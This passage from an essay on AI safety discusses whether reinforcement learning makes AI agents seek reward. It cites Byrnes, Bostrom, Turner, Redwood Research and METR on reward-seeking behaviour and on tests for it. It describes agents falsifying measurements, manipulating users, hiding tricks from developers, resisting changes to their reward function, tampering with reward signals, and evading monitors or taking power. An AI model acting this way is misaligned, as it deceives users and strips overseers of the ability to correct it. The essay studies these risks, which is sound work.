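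Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, shares Silver and Sutton's forecast. He expects future AI to get almost all of its tendencies from reinforcement learning, whereas current language models get most of theirs from text. But he thinks Silver and Sutton have left the hardest problem unsolved. Their fitness agent earns reward when the measurements look good and the user seems pleased. It could earn that reward by helping the user, but also by falsifying the step count or manipulating the user into giving good reports. Developers can correct these tricks until the agent is able to hide them or prevent the correction.

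Byrnes thinks the dispute about what reward does to a network matters less than Turner supposes. An agent may be ruthless because it reasons about its reward signal, or because years of reward have made ruthlessness seem natural to it, and people would suffer the same consequences in both cases.

A reader asked Byrnes why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that produced the feeling of having solved a famous problem, if people are reinforcement learners too. Byrnes answered that the brain's rewards include being liked and admired as well as pleasure and pain, and that this social reward can be strong enough for a prisoner to endure torture rather than betray friends. He hopes researchers can work out how social rewards operate and build something similar into machines. Another reader asked what would stop a group of such machines from admiring one another all day. Byrnes said he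 didn't fully understand human social instincts yet, and that his idea might only be the least bad plan available.

He was less worried about existing models, and in 2025 he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would soon correct without any new ideas. That prediction looks too optimistic after the incidents of 2026, although it was about the systems he considered less dangerous.

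Silver and Sutton's reply to the paperclip problem depends on the agent accepting correction. Early in training it probably would, because it could do little else. But if its goal is to maximise reward over the coming years, anyone who proposes to change the reward function is an obstacle to that goal. Silver and Sutton would need to explain why an agent that is good at long-term planning wouldn't plan to stop its users' complaints from changing its reward function.

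### Wrong or early?

Bostrom was wrong to treat the pursuit of reward as following almost from the definition of reinforcement learning. The agents that collected useless keys had learned from reward but pursued something else. His prediction about behaviour has been more accurate. As developers used more reinforcement learning, models took more account of the people and programs that score them, and sometimes acted against their users' wishes even when they could identify those wishes.

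Bostrom's expectation may have come true for a reason he didn't foresee. A language model can be trained on *Superintelligence*, and on many other descriptions of machines that will do anything for reward, before its reinforcement learning begins. Tice and colleagues found that text about badly behaved AI affects how a small model acts. If models seek reward partly because they have learned from such text that clever machines do, then reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. Researchers could test this by removing the text from the training data, applying the same reinforcement learning as o3 received, and repeating the experiment with the promise. If the late version still followed the grader as strongly, Bostrom's expectation would seem to have been correct but early. If it followed the grader less strongly, the expectation would have been at least partly self-fulfilling.

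Turner has proposed a stricter test. He would accept that a model had become a reward optimiser if, across many kinds of task, it chose reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time and interfered with the reward signal to get it, provided nobody had deliberately trained it to do so. Højmark's team could come close to testing the first condition with documents describing a grader that rewards abandoning the task.

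Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated computer and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. But it may not believe the offer, and training models to pass the test may only teach them to distrust such offers. A model that mainly wanted to stay in use would also pass, by giving up some reward now to avoid being replaced. METR similarly warns that punishing cheating whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

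The danger a reward-seeker poses depends on how long it has to earn its reward. If the score arrives after an hour of programming, the model has little time to do anything more ambitious than cheat. Redwood Research points out that taking power becomes a more plausible strategy if the model treats its entire deployment as one task. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a single stream of experience lasting for years.
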